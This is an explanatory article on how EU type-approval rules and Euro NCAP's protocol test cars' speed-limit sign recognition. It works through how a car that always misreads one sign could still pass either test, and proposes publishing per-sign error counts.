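The best way to compare a redesigned sign with the old one would again be to mount the two panels in turn on the same pole, this time on a closed road, and drive the car past each. The limit on the panels should differ from the one in the car's map, because otherwise the car could display the right number without reading the sign. The tester also has to clear the previous limit from the display before each pass, for instance by driving past a different sign first.

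If the car recognizes the old panel ten times out of ten and never recognizes the new one, the map and the placement can't be the reason for the failure. Testing one sign this way would take an afternoon, so it makes sense to start with the classes that failed on rendered images.

### What the EU requires

New cars in the European Union have had to include intelligent speed assistance since July 2024. The system shows the current speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or limits the car's speed. Drivers can switch it off, but it turns back on the next time the car starts. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the detailed requirements.

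An annex lists the signs for each country, along with the limit that the system should show for each type of vehicle. All of these signs concern speed. Some show a number, some end a limit, and others mark residential zones, motorways and towns, which change the limit without showing one. A car can meet these requirements without recognizing "children", "no motorcycles" or even stop signs.

The main test is a drive of 400 km on public roads, or a little over 300 km if the score has settled by then. At least a quarter of the distance must be on each of three types of road (urban, non-urban and motorway-like), and at least 15% must be in darkness. The score is

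$$TP_D=\frac{d_{\text{correct}}}{d_{\text{total}}}\times 100\%$$

where $d_{\text{total}}$ is the distance on which a listed sign or the national default determined the limit, and $d_{\text{correct}}$ is the part of it on which the system had the right one. The system must reach 90% overall and 80% on each type of road.

Hidden, missing, crooked or ambiguous signs don't count in the test unless the manufacturer wants them to. This removes many errors caused by sign placement, but not those caused by the map.

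The manufacturer, the testing organisation and the approval authority agree on the route, which doesn't have to cross a border. For the other member states, the manufacturer submits documents showing that it has analysed difficult situations there and checked its map data. Foreign signs can therefore get much less testing than domestic ones. The car may also rely on the driver to select the country, so a wrong speed limit abroad can result from a forgotten setting rather than the sign's design.

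In separate tests of individual signs, the testing organisation chooses at least three signs with a number and at least three that imply a limit. The system must have the right limit within two seconds of passing each sign. The car's map must not contain the positions of the numbered signs, so the car has to read them or get the information from other vehicles. Documents from the manufacturer are enough for the remaining signs on the list.

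### Whether manufacturers must follow a redesign

Manufacturers must keep the system up to the required reliability for at least 14 years after they build the car. If the system uses electronic data, they must also provide updates, including any needed when the official list of signs changes. Map updates must come at least once a year, and all data updates are free for the first seven years. On paper, manufacturers must therefore respond to a redesign, but it is less clear whether they must supply a new classifier for the camera, because the wording mainly suits maps.

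The checks are less strict than the duty itself. The manufacturer can leave a sign out of the score if a country introduced it less than 12 months before the approval test. When authorities later check cars already on the market, they also disregard any sign that has no number and was added to the list after the car's approval, unless the manufacturer wants it included.

A redrawn motorway sign could fall under this exemption if it counts as an additional sign on the list. It might on the Czech list, which has separate entries for two generations of motorway signs, the older valid until the end of 2025. A car approved before the new entry was added could then misread the new sign without failing the check. The exemption doesn't apply to signs with a number, so a redrawn 50 sign would still count in the check.

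The list also has to be updated when signs change. The September 2023 consolidated version of the regulation includes one amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation correcting certain language versions of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2023), which only corrected translations. That version predates Spain's 2025 reform, after which old and new signs will both be in use for years. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the parent law to simplify vehicle requirements and tests, so the approval procedure may change again.

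### What Euro NCAP rewards

Manufacturers don't need points from Euro NCAP to sell a car, but they want a good rating. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) describes a more demanding drive than the EU test. The drive must cover at least 2,000 km in three to five countries, with at least a fifth of the distance in each. Within each country, at least 60% of the driving is on highways and only 5 to 10% is on urban roads.

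The car gets two points for showing the correct limit over more than 80% of the distance, and two more for its event score. An event is a change in the actual limit or in the displayed limit. The laboratory also counts the first time the car correctly ignores a sign meant only for snow or for other vehicles. A change in the displayed limit is valid if it comes within two seconds of the change on the road, or within ten metres at low speed.

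Euro NCAP has apparently relaxed its threshold for the event score. The 2024 draft of *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* set it at 80%. The current protocol has "80 -10%", which seems to mean 80% with a tolerance of ten points. The worst car in Thatcham's tests scored 74.3%, so it would have missed the draft threshold but met the current one, if the routes and the counting were comparable.

The distance score covers every kind of limit, but the event score covers only those that the manufacturer claims the car can handle. If a manufacturer makes no claim for residential zones, errors on those signs don't lower the event score. It is fair to judge a system by what its manufacturer claims it can do, as long as the published result also lists what the manufacturer left out.

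Three more points are for harder limits, such as those that depend on rain or the time of day. For these, the manufacturer submits evidence that the system works in at least 80% of typical driving in ten named countries and in at least half of all the countries that Euro NCAP covers. A car can also earn two points for streaming speed-limit data continuously, or one point for over-the-air updates at least every quarter. These points encourage manufacturers to keep their maps current, which may hide a camera's failure on a redrawn sign, but they don't directly reward retraining the classifier. Like the EU rules, this part of the protocol gives no points for reading signs such as "children" or "no trucks".

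### Passing with a sign that the car always misreads

A car can score well in either test even if it always misreads one sign. In the EU test, a car that is wrong only where that sign applies still passes if the sign governs no more than 10% of the whole route and no more than 20% of the distance on any type of road. If a 400 km test includes 100 km of urban driving, the car could show the wrong limit for 20 km of the urban driving and still pass. A residential zone is often only a few hundred metres long, and the agreed route may not include one.

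The separate sign tests make this less likely, but not by much. The Czech list has twelve numerical limits, from 20 to 130 km/h. If a car always misreads one of them and the testing organisation picks three at random, the chance that it picks only signs the car can read is

$$\binom{11}{3}\bigg/\binom{12}{3}=\frac{165}{220}=75\%$$

If the car misreads two of the twelve, a random selection of three still has a 55% chance of missing both. A testing organisation that knows which numbers cars tend to confuse can choose better than at random, and it is free to test more than three.

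Three of the 17 cars in Zagreb misread the 90 sign both times, once with a red border and once with a black one. Two of these three also misread the 100 sign both times. Two passes are too few to prove that a car always misreads a sign, but the errors were clearly not random.

In Euro NCAP's test, a car could show the wrong limit on every urban road and still show the right one for at least 90% of the distance. The event score would drop more, because limits change more often in towns. But a single sign that accounts for 5% of the events can lower that score by only five points, even if the car never reads it correctly.

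A car that was wrong throughout one country would fall short of the distance threshold, because each country makes up at least a fifth of the route. It would lose two points, and the total wouldn't show that all the errors were in one country.

Lowering the chance of a hidden failure wouldn't require much more driving. The laboratory already has to record every event to calculate the event score, so Euro NCAP could publish how many times the car passed each sign in each country and how many errors it made. If the car passed a rare sign only twice and made an error both times, that would be enough reason to put the sign on a test track and drive past it ten more times.
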